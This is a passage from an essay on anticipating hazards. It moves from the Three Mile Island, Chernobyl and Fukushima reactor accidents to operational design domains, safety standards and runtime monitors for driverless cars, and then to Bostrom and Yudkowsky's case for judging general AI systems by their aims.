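On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce the pressure in a reactor, as it should have, and then stuck open. Water drained out for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took it to mean the valve had closed.

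Emergency cooling started automatically. The operators judged the amount of water by the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the coolant circuit. With the valve stuck open at the top of that tank, the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned to worry about filling the system completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was soon above the water, and the cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the flow alone.

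Loss of coolant was on the regulators' list, but they had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to leaks of this size. This affected other parts of the safety analysis, including the one for hydrogen. In licensing the plant, the owner and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would not reach a significant concentration in the containment until weeks after a large break. In the accident, steam and hot zirconium produced enough hydrogen within ten hours to burn or explode, and the pressure in the building jumped by 28 pounds per square inch.

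Several people had already described what would go wrong. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressuriser level rose there too, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. The plant avoided serious harm because the reactor was at only 9% power and someone closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in a memorandum that the same event at full power would quite possibly uncover the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another power company raised the problem separately. The manufacturer and the NRC investigated Davis-Besse, but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

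Perrow's answer was that warnings look like background noise until an accident reveals which of them mattered. That is a fair point about vague warnings, but these described the same misleading sequence and the mistake that operators would make. His theory better explains what happened in the control room, where more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident and the alarm printer ran well over an hour behind events. The operators faced an interaction that they could not understand in time, although somebody else had understood it more than a year earlier.

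#### How Leveson's method would approach the accident

Leveson's hazard analysis, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), begins with the losses that people want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, such as a core without enough cooling. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including the commands they give and the information they get back. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous:

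- to leave it out;
- to give it at all;
- to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Finally, they look for reasons why a controller might do the dangerous thing.

Applied to Three Mile Island, the method would produce the same entry, "operators reduce emergency cooling while the core still needs it", whether the leak came from a pipe or a valve. The analysts would then ask why competent operators might do this. One answer is that they believe the reactor is full of water, which would lead the analysts to examine the pressuriser gauge and the indicator light. The method resembles nuclear engineers' practice of grouping events by their effects, but it includes mistaken beliefs as well as broken equipment.

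It is easy to get the right answer when the accident has already happened. Leveson and John Thomas report better evidence in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). They write that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found the same scenarios and more, and was sometimes the only method to find a real accident that the analysts had not heard about. But Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method, so independent trials would carry more weight. STPA, which some engineers now apply to AI systems, also relies on a list that can be incomplete. If the analysts leave a controller or a physical effect out of the diagram, they will not ask what it might do.

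### Chernobyl, 1986

The Chernobyl accident happened during a test of a safeguard against an accident on the designers' list. The worst accident that Soviet designers planned for was the rupture of a large pipe in the cooling circuit. If the plant lost outside power at the same time, the turbine was supposed to generate enough electricity as it slowed down to keep feeding water to the reactor. Nobody had shown that this worked at Unit 4 before the unit opened in 1983, and the staff were testing it on 26 April 1986 when the reactor exploded.

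The Soviet Union at first blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the plant's operators. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a reassessment by the IAEA's safety advisers, shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. The operators began the test at 200 megawatts of heat, because they had failed to reach the planned 700, and they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods. As the turbine slowed, the pumps it powered slowed too, so more water boiled. In this reactor, under these conditions, boiling strengthened the chain reaction.

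The emergency shutdown probably made things worse. Each control rod had a length of graphite below its neutron-absorbing section, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, there was water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction there became stronger at first. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. The advisers thought this effect was probably decisive in destroying the reactor, but they could not be certain.

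The designers had listed the broken pipe but were wrong about its consequences. According to a Soviet state commission whose report the IAEA reproduced, they calculated that the reactor would shut itself down if the core lost its water, so they saw no need to study how to shut it down after a leak. Calculations in 1980 and 1985 showed that the chain reaction would grow sharply instead. The commission found no such calculations for power levels below half of the maximum, the range in which the test took place. The space around the core could handle the steam from two burst fuel channels. If more burst, the pressure could lift the 2,000-tonne cover and break all the remaining channels.

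The Soviet designers had good reason to doubt the false belief about losing water well before 1986, even though it sounds like one of Downer's epistemic accidents. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had revealed similar weaknesses, and the following year a commission recommended further work on the emergency shutdown. In late 1983 engineers measured the control-rod effect while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and again at Chernobyl Unit 4. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised to change the rods but did not. The IAEA's advisers thought there had been a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never occur, but they occurred "in almost every detail" in the test.

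### Fukushima, 2011

The main gap in Fukushima Daiichi's list of accidents was that the tsunami it assumed was too low. *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events* (Liu, 2025) gives the height of the original design tsunami as 4 metres, which the owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised to 5.7 metres. The tsunami on 11 March 2011 reached about 14 metres above sea level.

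The earthquake had already cut off the grid supply. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators supplied power until the tsunami arrived. According to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), the flood then knocked out all power at Units 1, 2 and 4. Unit 3 had battery power until 13 March. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived, and the fuel at Units 5 and 6, which stood on higher ground, stayed cool.

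TEPCO and its regulators had considered earthquakes, tsunamis and the loss of the grid, but had not prepared for a long loss of all power at several reactors. The National Diet's commission found that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had told plant owners that they did not need to consider a station blackout, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. The agency then asked the owners to write the justification for this decision.

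The commission also found that TEPCO and the agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. In 2008 TEPCO made a trial calculation in which a wave of about 15 metres reached the plant. According to a later IAEA investigation described by ICSF, the company decided it needed further studies, and neither it nor the regulator took precautions in the meantime. NucNet's *Japan thought major nuclear accident was simply unthinkable says IAEA Fukushima report* recounts that the IAEA's investigators traced this partly to a widespread assumption in Japan that such an accident was "simply unthinkable".

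The commission concluded that the direct causes were "all foreseeable", but Liu classes all three reactor accidents as unforeseen. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives in March 2025, ruling that they could not have foreseen a wave high enough to flood the site.

Part of the dispute is about how much detail a prediction needs. Everyone involved had foreseen tsunamis, and some of TEPCO's engineers had calculated one of about the right height. The judges were applying a much stricter test, which was whether the evidence was strong enough to make the executives criminally responsible. The historical record didn't settle the height either. Liu calculates that tsunamis in the region between 1704 and 1933 averaged 22.8 metres, and that adding one standard deviation would have given a design height of 29.5 metres. The figure is rough because wave heights vary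 greatly along a coast, but it illustrates how much the design height depends on which past waves the designers count.

### Known beforehand, or obvious only afterwards?

D'Auria and Duffey, two specialists in reactor safety, describe the three disasters as "avoidable accidents but only afterwards" in *Innovation Needs in Nuclear Reactor Safety and Risk* (2022). Kroll, Smart and colleagues take the opposite view in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a review of past disasters for lessons about AI. They call it a misconception that accidents such as these three result from inherently unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people knew about the hazards but did not act on them, for organisational, political and economic reasons.

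The official inquiries mostly support Kroll and colleagues. In each case somebody had found the crucial weakness more than a year before the accident, but someone with the power to act then judged it unimportant or put off dealing with it. These accidents are therefore weaker evidence for Perrow's theory than they first appear. They also differ from Downer's cases, in which engineers have good reasons for their mistaken belief until the accident happens.

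But investigators search for warnings after a disaster, when they know what to look for. A large industry produces many warnings about accidents that never happen. Nobody seems to have counted how many of those were as specific as the Davis-Besse memorandum or the 2008 tsunami calculation, so it is hard to say how well a careful organisation could have picked out the warnings that mattered. The warnings found after disasters show that the lists of accidents could have been better, but not that a good list would have been complete.

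The three accidents also suggest different remedies. At Chernobyl, longer control rods would have removed the danger that engineers had measured. At Fukushima, TEPCO could have built a higher wall. It could also have followed Wildavsky's advice and prepared for a total loss of power from any cause. The National Diet's commission thought that measures American regulators had ordered after the September 2001 terrorist attacks might have prevented the accident. Those measures were intended for attacks, but pumps and power supplies that survive an explosion can also be useful after a flood.

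### Predicted and actual core damage

If lists leave out important accidents, reactors should suffer core damage more often than probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) predicts. In the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. CleanTechnica's *The Nuclear Industry's Really Bad Safety Analysis* (2020), an article on a website that favours renewable energy, puts the world's experience at very roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one accident so far. There have been more, though the number depends on what one counts.

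The table gives the chance of seeing at least as many accidents as actually happened if the true rate were one in 20,000. It assumes that accidents occur independently and at a constant rate. If the expected number is *m*, the chance of at least *n* accidents is then

1 − e<sup>−m</sup> × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m<sup>n−1</sup>/(n−1)!).

For the United States alone, with about 5,000 reactor-years, *m* is 0.25. For the world it is 1.

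| Accidents counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States only: Three Mile Island | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| World, without Chernobyl; Fukushima as one | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| World; Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| World; Fukushima as three | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |

The row that counts Fukushima as three accidents is misleading. It makes the prediction look very bad by treating the three meltdowns as independent, when one wave caused them all. Counting Fukushima once is a fairer test of the estimate, though three is the right count for predicting how many cores will melt. Risk assessments that treat each reactor separately have a related weakness, since they can miss an event that disables several reactors at once.

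Chernobyl's place in the comparison is debatable, because Rasmussen's team made their estimate for American plants, not for a Soviet reactor with graphite in its core. But the table also leaves out some earlier and smaller accidents, such as the partial fuel melt at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. CleanTechnica counts at least nine cases of core damage worldwide, which would raise the rate to about one in 2,200.

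Other estimates are similar. In The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014), Downer cites one calculation of a serious meltdown every 3,000 reactor-years and another of one every 1,300 to 3,600. These calculations date from 2011 and 2012, when the world had accumulated only about 15,000 reactor-years. Dividing the same number of meltdowns by today's larger total gives a lower rate.

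Downer contrasts these figures with the French manufacturer Areva's claim that its new EPR would suffer core damage about once in 1.6 million reactor-years. This enormous gap does not disprove the claim, because none of the damaged reactors was an EPR. Defenders of nuclear power add that owners have improved older plants too, so an average over the industry's whole history exaggerates the present risk. That is plausible, but they cannot yet demonstrate an improvement of that size from the accident record.

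Downer replies that experts can explain away any accident. He observes in The Ecologist that after Fukushima, many commentators stressed the failings of Japanese regulators and so treated the disaster as a "Japanese" accident instead of a "nuclear" one. If people drop every accident from the count for a reason they discovered afterwards, the remaining record will always look good. He has a point, although some exclusions are reasonable. The Soviet design broke the country's own safety rules, and anyone could have established that before 1986. The collusion between TEPCO and its regulator is a weaker reason to exclude an accident, because risk assessments elsewhere also assume that owners and regulators do their jobs.

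In *Disowning Fukushima* (2013), Downer goes further and suggests that reliable calculations of this kind are impossible. The accident record cannot establish that. Two or three independent accidents are too few to distinguish a rate of one in 20,000 from one in 7,000 with much confidence. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* uses the dollar cost of damage to include over three times as many events as studies based only on the international severity scale. This helps with the shortage of data, but an expensive repair does not necessarily mean that a core was close to melting. The record is still evidence against treating one in 20,000 as a safe upper limit for reactors everywhere.

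### What the defenders reply

Engineers can point out that nobody regards the list as finished. After Fukushima, an NRC task force found two flaws in the use of design-basis events, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the 'Design-Basis Event'*. Designers may choose the wrong event, as they did with the tsunami, and the approach does not encourage them to plan for anything worse. The task force recommended more use of PRA and more protection beyond the design basis. American plants now keep portable pumps and generators that workers can connect when the installed equipment fails, whatever the cause. Keeping this equipment is a concession to Wildavsky as well as a revision of the list.

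Revision works best when failures are frequent and small. Downer argues that reliability calculations for aircraft cannot work in principle but do work in practice because of how engineers manage reliability in aviation, under conditions that reactors do not share. Airlines fly huge numbers of similar aircraft, and manufacturers change the designs slowly and learn from many faults and crashes. Reactors are far fewer and more varied, and their owners cannot wait for a series of meltdowns to learn from. They can learn from near misses such as Davis-Besse and Leningrad, but only if someone acts on them. D'Auria and Duffey also criticize the "stress tests" of existing plants after Fukushima as checks of documents that did not include running an old diesel generator for 40 hours to see whether it would survive a long blackout.

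A better argument for the classical method is that PRA had found the danger at Three Mile Island before the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island noted that the Reactor Safety Study had rated small leaks much more likely than large breaks and had found that they could have the same consequences. By the study's figures, such an accident should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run. This is strong evidence that hazard analysis could have foreseen the accident, but it is less reassuring about regulators, because the NRC had not used the study systematically when reviewing designs. In its overview, *A Warning*, the commission worried that many of the technical fixes others had proposed did not address the basic problem, which it saw in organisations, procedures and attitudes.

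The containment at Three Mile Island also worked. Engineers had sized it for listed accidents, but it protected the public from an event they had not expected. The commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while more than 20 million remained in the reactor's cooling system, the containment and the auxiliary building. Much larger amounts of noble gases escaped, but these disperse and do not build up in the body as iodine does. The containment also withstood the hydrogen burn, although the licensing analysis had ruled out significant hydrogen so early in an accident. Liu notes that the jump in pressure was within the building's design limits.

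At Fukushima, the containments also needed cooling, and the flood had cut off the power for it. Hydrogen leaked into the outer buildings and exploded, and large amounts of radioactive material escaped. An IAEA mission concluded that the plant had too little defence in depth against tsunamis. A strong barrier can contain many accidents that nobody listed, but it may not contain one that also disables the equipment it depends on.

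Newer designs try to avoid this dependence. The Westinghouse AP1000, for example, uses gravity, natural circulation and stored water to cool its core for 72 hours without pumps or outside power. This removes many ways an accident could start or get worse, including some the designers never considered. D'Auria and Duffey nevertheless call the move towards wider use of such passive systems "questionable", and Downer's theory implies that any unfamiliar design will rest on some mistaken beliefs of its own.

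Unit 1 at Fukushima already had a passive system. Its isolation condenser let steam from the reactor rise into a tank of water, condense and flow back by gravity. The valves on its pipes were designed to close if the circuit that detected broken pipes lost power, so that they would stop a leak even if the detector failed. The list of accidents the plant was designed for included a broken pipe but not this flood. A Japanese government inquiry concluded that the flood cut the power to the circuit, which closed the valves and shut off the cooling. The National Diet's commission found that TEPCO had no manual or training for running the condenser in these circumstances, and that the staff were slow to check whether it was working. By TEPCO's analysis, damage to the core began just over three hours after the tsunami.

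## Limiting where an autonomous machine may operate

The engineers who design a reactor can at least study its site, but a driverless car may meet anything that people put on a road, including, as Marron and colleagues point out, things invented after it was built. Companies that develop such cars therefore restrict them to a range of places and conditions small enough to study, and widen that range as evidence comes in. A company might start in daylight and dry weather on the slower streets of one suburb, and add night, rain, motorways and other cities later.

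### The operational design domain

The car's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions that the company chooses, and each condition adds requirements for the designers to meet. If the domain includes night, the cameras and radars must detect and correctly classify objects in poor light, as Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) explain in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*. If the domain includes city streets, the car must follow the local traffic rules and cope with everyone who uses those streets. Excluding night saves the designers some of this work, but the car must then be off the road by dusk.

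Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that engineers have often relied on a person, such as a pilot who stays out of extreme weather, to keep a machine inside its domain. A driverless car has to do this itself. It must not start trips that would take it outside the domain, and it must respond safely when conditions change on the way, for example when a downpour starts despite a sunny forecast.

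Some checks are easy. Software can compare the car's position with a boundary on a map, check the time and look up the weather before a trip. Rain sensors and the range of the laser scanners give a rough measure of visibility, and the car can test its own brakes and cameras. Other checks depend on interpreting a scene. Koopman and Widen describe a lane that looks open but is only for construction vehicles. A human driver could tell this from the "road closed" signs in the lanes beside it. If the car's software misreads those signs, it will also fail to detect that the car has left its domain.

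### How much a smaller world helps

Suppose engineers describe traffic by twenty conditions, such as the weather, the light, the road surface and the behaviour of the nearest pedestrian, and allow five values for each. That gives about 95 trillion (5<sup>20</sup>) combinations. A thousand simulators, each running one combination per second, would need about 3,000 years to try them all. If the ODD excludes two of the five values for every condition, about 3.5 billion (3<sup>20</sup>) combinations remain, and the same simulators could finish in about 40 days.

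Limiting the domain helps enormously in theory, but a simulator may misrepresent the real world, and tests on a track take far longer than a second. Testers therefore often settle for pairwise coverage, which requires every value of each condition to appear in at least one test with every value of every other condition. With twenty conditions of five values each, there are 4,750 pairs to cover. This takes at least 25 tests, because any two conditions have 25 pairs of values and each test includes only one of them. Fifty tests are enough, because 25 well-chosen tests can cover six conditions, and engineers can combine two such sets to cover up to 36.

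Pairwise coverage is popular because one or two conditions are enough to trigger most ordinary software faults. But fifty tests can include at most 40% of the possible combinations of three values, and at most 8% of the combinations of four. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, cite a fatal crash of a car in automated mode that resulted from a combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Even if engineers had listed all four, the car could have passed every pairwise test without encountering that combination. Pairwise coverage also omits unlisted conditions, values between the chosen five, and the order of events.

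### Where the car stops

When a car leaves its domain or develops a fault, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which a crash is acceptably unlikely. The new UN rules on automated driving call this a "mitigated risk condition". According to AUTOCRYPT's vendor guide, *The UN GTR for ADS*, the rules distinguish systems that may ask a person to take over from systems that don't need a person. If the person does not respond, the vehicle must reach this condition by itself.

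The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a vehicle at a complete stop with its parking brake on. The vehicle may be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space. The rules specify when it must reach this condition, but not how or where.

Where an autonomous vehicle stops can matter a great deal. Thieme and colleagues recount that in June 2022 more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees moved them. That September another stopped on streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. These vehicles were inside their operating domains. Nobody was hurt, but a blocked street could also stop an ambulance. A response that is safe in the event it was designed for can do harm in another, as happened when valves closed on Fukushima's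 isolation condenser.

A single cause can also disable many vehicles in a fleet at once. Koopman and Widen cite a group of robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco, reportedly because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile phone network. They ask what would happen after an earthquake, when communications and traffic lights might fail across the city just as emergency crews needed the roads.

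Regulators may not learn of every vehicle that stops in an unsafe place. In an April 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering society SAE pointed out that the draft UN text did not require a report when a vehicle reached its risk condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place. In a paper dated September, Britain listed further open questions, including how to define the risk condition and what should happen after a vehicle reaches it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Another British paper suggested that the rules might need to cover cases where remote help is expected but does not arrive.

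### What the standards add

Four standards deal with different ways a car can cause harm. The oldest, ISO 26262, covers faults. Its 2018 edition defines a hazard more narrowly than usual, as a source of harm caused by "malfunctioning behavior", so a toaster that sets fire to a cloth while working properly would not count as a hazard. Engineers rate each hazardous event by the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation, and controllability, which is how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm. The rating determines how strict the safety measures must be. Koopman and Widen note that controllability is a problematic measure for a car with no driver.

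Learned software fits this kind of standard badly. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, compare its typical error rates with the targets in functional safety standards. At the strictest safety level, a function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Learned classifiers typically get between one in ten and one in a thousand cases wrong, even after developers have taken many of the usual precautions. The comparison is rough, since a car processes many successive images of an object and one mistake need not cause a crash. Adler and Klaes add that the standards apply these targets only to random hardware faults. For software, the standards prescribe development methods meant for code that programmers write by hand.

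ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm without any fault, which may come from a gap in the specification or from a technical limit, such as a camera that a low sun can dazzle. It sorts driving scenarios into a grid:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A low sun hides a red light from the camera | The camera sees a red light on a cloudy day |
| Unknown | An object that nobody has considered, and that the car would hit | An object that nobody has considered, but that the car would avoid anyway |

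Developers look for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and test driving. When they find one, they can improve the car or change its operational design domain to exclude that scenario. They may release the car when the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. This is difficult to judge because they have to estimate how much danger remains in scenarios they have not found. Whether test driving can settle that is a separate statistical question.

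UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. It counts injuries to people and animals and damage to property and the environment as losses, and it includes long lists of prompts for things engineers might forget. The company must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the assumptions in its safety case still hold once the cars are on the road. If a safety case assumed one hard braking per 1,000 miles and the fleet recorded five, engineers would have to find out why, even if no car had crashed.

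Such warning signs are useful only if they predict harm. In October 2026, the European Commission told a UN working group about an encouraging test on driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But those records were of human drivers, and driverless cars may fail in ways that a short following distance does not reveal.

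ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers vehicle components that use AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle, justify their training and test data, and analyse why the component makes mistakes. If the developers of a pedestrian detector had few pictures of people in wheelchairs, for instance, they would be expected to find that gap before the car went on the road. Developers then have to argue that the remaining mistakes are tolerable.

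### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Engineers can also guard against software mistakes while the car is driving. In runtime assurance, a complex controller, often with learned parts, drives the car while a simple monitor checks its commands. If a command would bring the car too close to a limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller. Engineers can verify the monitor, the switch and the simpler controller by traditional methods, so they do not have to prove that the complex one is safe. Rueß and Burton note that engineers sometimes call this a "Simplex" architecture.

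The argument needs a set of safe states, *S*. Engineers must show that if the simple controller takes over anywhere in *S*, the car stays in *S*. The monitor must then switch before the complex controller leaves *S*. Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. If the brakes take *t* seconds to respond and then slow the car at a constant rate *a*, it needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

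to stop. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is about 26 metres. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, it is 45 metres. A monitor that assumed a dry road would switch 19 metres too late.

The monitor must therefore measure the speed, the distance to the obstacle and the grip of the tyres, or use a safe estimate of each. Speed is easy to measure, but grip is hard to judge before the car brakes, so a cautious designer might assume that the road is always wet and accept a slower car. Distance is the hardest of the three, because a monitor that relies on the same camera and learned software as the main controller will miss the same obstacles. A radar or laser scanner can often measure the distance to a solid object without identifying it, which gives the monitor some independence from the main controller.

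Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, treat this dependence as a common-cause failure. They calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1%. As with the two diesel generators, the calculation holds only if failures are independent, and all five sensors may miss an object that was missing from the training data.

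Bloomfield and colleagues divide the monitor's work among three guards. The first checks whether the surroundings differ from those the system was designed and trained for, the second checks the condition of the learned model, and the third checks whether the system's inputs and outputs stay within permitted limits. Large differences in the surroundings are fairly easy to detect. A light sensor, for example, can show that it is too dark to fly a drone.

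Subtle differences are harder to detect. One method trains a network to give a confidence score along with each answer. During training, a low score moves the answer closer to the correct one but incurs a penalty, which encourages the network to give low scores where it is likely to be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues cite evidence that such a score can reveal unfamiliar surroundings. But the score is not a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and repeat the process whenever they change the model.

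Another method makes small changes to the image features that most influence a model's answer and counts how often the answer stays the same. This can show that the model is unstable, but not that the surroundings are unfamiliar, because the model may give the same wrong answer after every change when it processes an object that was not in its training data.

A monitor that is too sensitive may make a car brake for shadows, and the car behind may then run into it. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend analysing false alarms and missed dangers together, for the wider system as well as for the monitor. A monitor also enforces only the limits its designers set. One that prevents collisions with solid objects does not stop a car from driving into wet concrete, as a robotaxi did in San Francisco. Runtime assurance replaces a list of situations with a much shorter list of limits, which is easier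 to check but can also be incomplete.

### The critics

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, think the definitions in the older standards still assume a human driver. They identify four characteristics of autonomous vehicles that engineers used to leave the driver to handle. The first is that the vehicles operate in an open world. ISO 21448 allows for some hazards being discovered after release, but it assumes that developers will have found enough of them beforehand. This may be impossible if most of the danger comes from a very large number of extremely rare hazards, because fixing the ones that turn up will hardly reduce the total danger.

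The vehicles must also enforce their own limits, including ones the designers did not know about. If few people in the training data wore yellow, the car may fail to recognise that a construction worker in yellow is directing traffic, or even that the worker is a person. The designers would not have thought to exclude yellow clothing from the operational design domain (ODD), and the car would have no way to detect that it had reached a limit. The most serious objection to restricting vehicles to an ODD is that both the fallback and the monitor depend on detecting that something is wrong.

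Koopman and Widen's other two characteristics concern the society around the car. The car joins a loosely organised system of fire crews, other road users and other robotaxis, which its designers do not control. A human driver who sees a large fire ahead may take another route, but a robotaxi may drive on and get in the way. The car must also satisfy legal and ethical constraints beyond lowering total risk. Many people would object to Koopman and Widen's hypothetical technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed.

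They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which an acceptable level of risk is only one. Another might require a vehicle to pull out of the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever crash risk the software calculates. They would also remove the words "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, so that a company could no longer disclaim responsibility for what happens outside the ODD. This change closes a real loophole, but it does not tell engineers how to produce evidence about an unlimited range of surroundings, and in practice engineers would still have to rely on a good fallback.

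Rueß and Burton describe a similar problem from the perspective of computer science. They write that traditional safety engineering relies on a person who can take over, behaviour predictable enough to test, a well-defined setting, and a complete and correct specification before anyone uses the system. Automatic emergency braking can't rely on a person taking over because it must act faster than a person can, and learned software in an open setting undermines the other assumptions.

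Rueß and Burton accept that companies can restrict what the AI does, add a verified monitor or collect enormous numbers of driving scenarios. But they doubt that anyone can tell when the collection is large enough, and they think such restrictions suit only a small class of systems. They describe their paper as provocative and partly speculative. Robotaxi companies have since used much the same restrictions to carry passengers without drivers in several cities, so the class is larger than Rueß and Burton suggested. However, running such a service doesn't prove that the safety argument behind it is sound.

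### The industry's reply

Driverless-car companies answer that people also meet situations nobody foresaw, and that a car need not handle all of them if it does less harm than a human driver. Koopman and Widen report that Waymo and Cruise made this comparison the main criterion in their public statements about safety. According to UN News, the UN rules similarly require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human. Koopman and Widen object that a fair group of human drivers is hard to choose for the comparison, and that a good average can hide a new danger to particular people.

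The industry's other reply is that nobody has to finish the list before release, as long as companies keep monitoring their cars and correcting them. The UN rules also take this approach, and carmakers support them. According to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, was satisfied with the rules, particularly with how they bridge different national approval systems.

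Countries voted on identical rules for self-driving cars under two agreements. Under the older one, from 1958, a vehicle made in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to it and took part under the other. An official told AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. In the United States, the federal road safety agency is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on emergency crews, remote assistance and safety cases. Its consultation runs until July 2027.

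Drafters already plan at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

Those who reply this way concede much of what the critics say about incomplete lists. The two sides still disagree about release, when a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk even though some hazards will be discovered only later. This is easier to show for a narrow ODD, because fewer surprises can happen on a few familiar streets at low speed. Each extension makes it harder, and evidence from the old streets may apply poorly to the new ones.

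To correct cars already in service, engineers also need to find out why one failed. Some developers are moving to "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from interpreting sensor data to choosing the manoeuvre. In a paper for the UN working group in October 2026, Japan noted that such systems can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy in new places. It also warned that investigators may be unable to see how the model reached a decision, reproduce the failure or establish its cause. Japan proposed that the group identify the problems specific to these systems before deciding whether the rules need to change.

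## Judging a general system by what it is trying to do

The makers of a driverless car can choose which streets it drives on, but people want a general-purpose agent partly for tasks its makers never listed. Restricting it to a few well-studied settings would remove much of the reason for building it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky instead propose judging such a system by its aims. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, a system about as versatile as a person, but their reasoning applies to any machine that acts in settings its designers have not considered.

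### From many contexts to one aim

Engineers can specify good behaviour locally, by stating what a machine should do in each situation, as in a rule that cuts a toaster's power after three minutes. They can also specify it non-locally, by stating what the machine's actions should lead to without prescribing the actions themselves.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that local specification fails for a general system. They compare such a system with people, who do millions of different things to feed themselves. Nobody could write a short description of those actions, although they share a purpose. People have also coped with environments their ancestors never encountered, such as the vacuum on the Moon. A system that works in thousands of contexts would likewise have no short list of safe actions. Its makers would have to specify good behaviour by its consequences, for example by requiring that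 its actions not result in harm to humans.

A toaster cannot meet that requirement in a new setting, because it cannot predict what will happen when it heats an object. A general system would have to make such predictions itself. Its makers could not check its behaviour in every context, so they would have to verify what it is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this sounds bad. They imagine an engineer who has no idea how an aircraft will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but promises that the design is very safe. The promise is evidence of safety only if the engineer's method would not have led to the same promise about an unsafe aircraft.

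They list three differences from the ethics of ordinary machines. Programmers who do everything right may still be unable to predict what the AI will do, even if they can predict that it will be safe. Verification is harder because it concerns the system's aims rather than its behaviour in each context. And engineers have to build ethical thinking into the system, since it has to work out for itself which outcomes are acceptable.

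One step in this argument holds only when nobody can calculate an upper limit on a machine's possible effects. Engineers can calculate the most that a reactor's containment must withstand, so they can design it to meet a requirement about consequences without predicting anything.

The requirement is also less simple than it looks. A surgeon injures patients to cure them, and an agent that helps one company win a contract may cause people at another company to lose their jobs. "Not harmful to humans" is short because it relies on the reader to supply the meaning of "harmful". The makers of a general system would have to supply that meaning some other way.

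### Why Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to win

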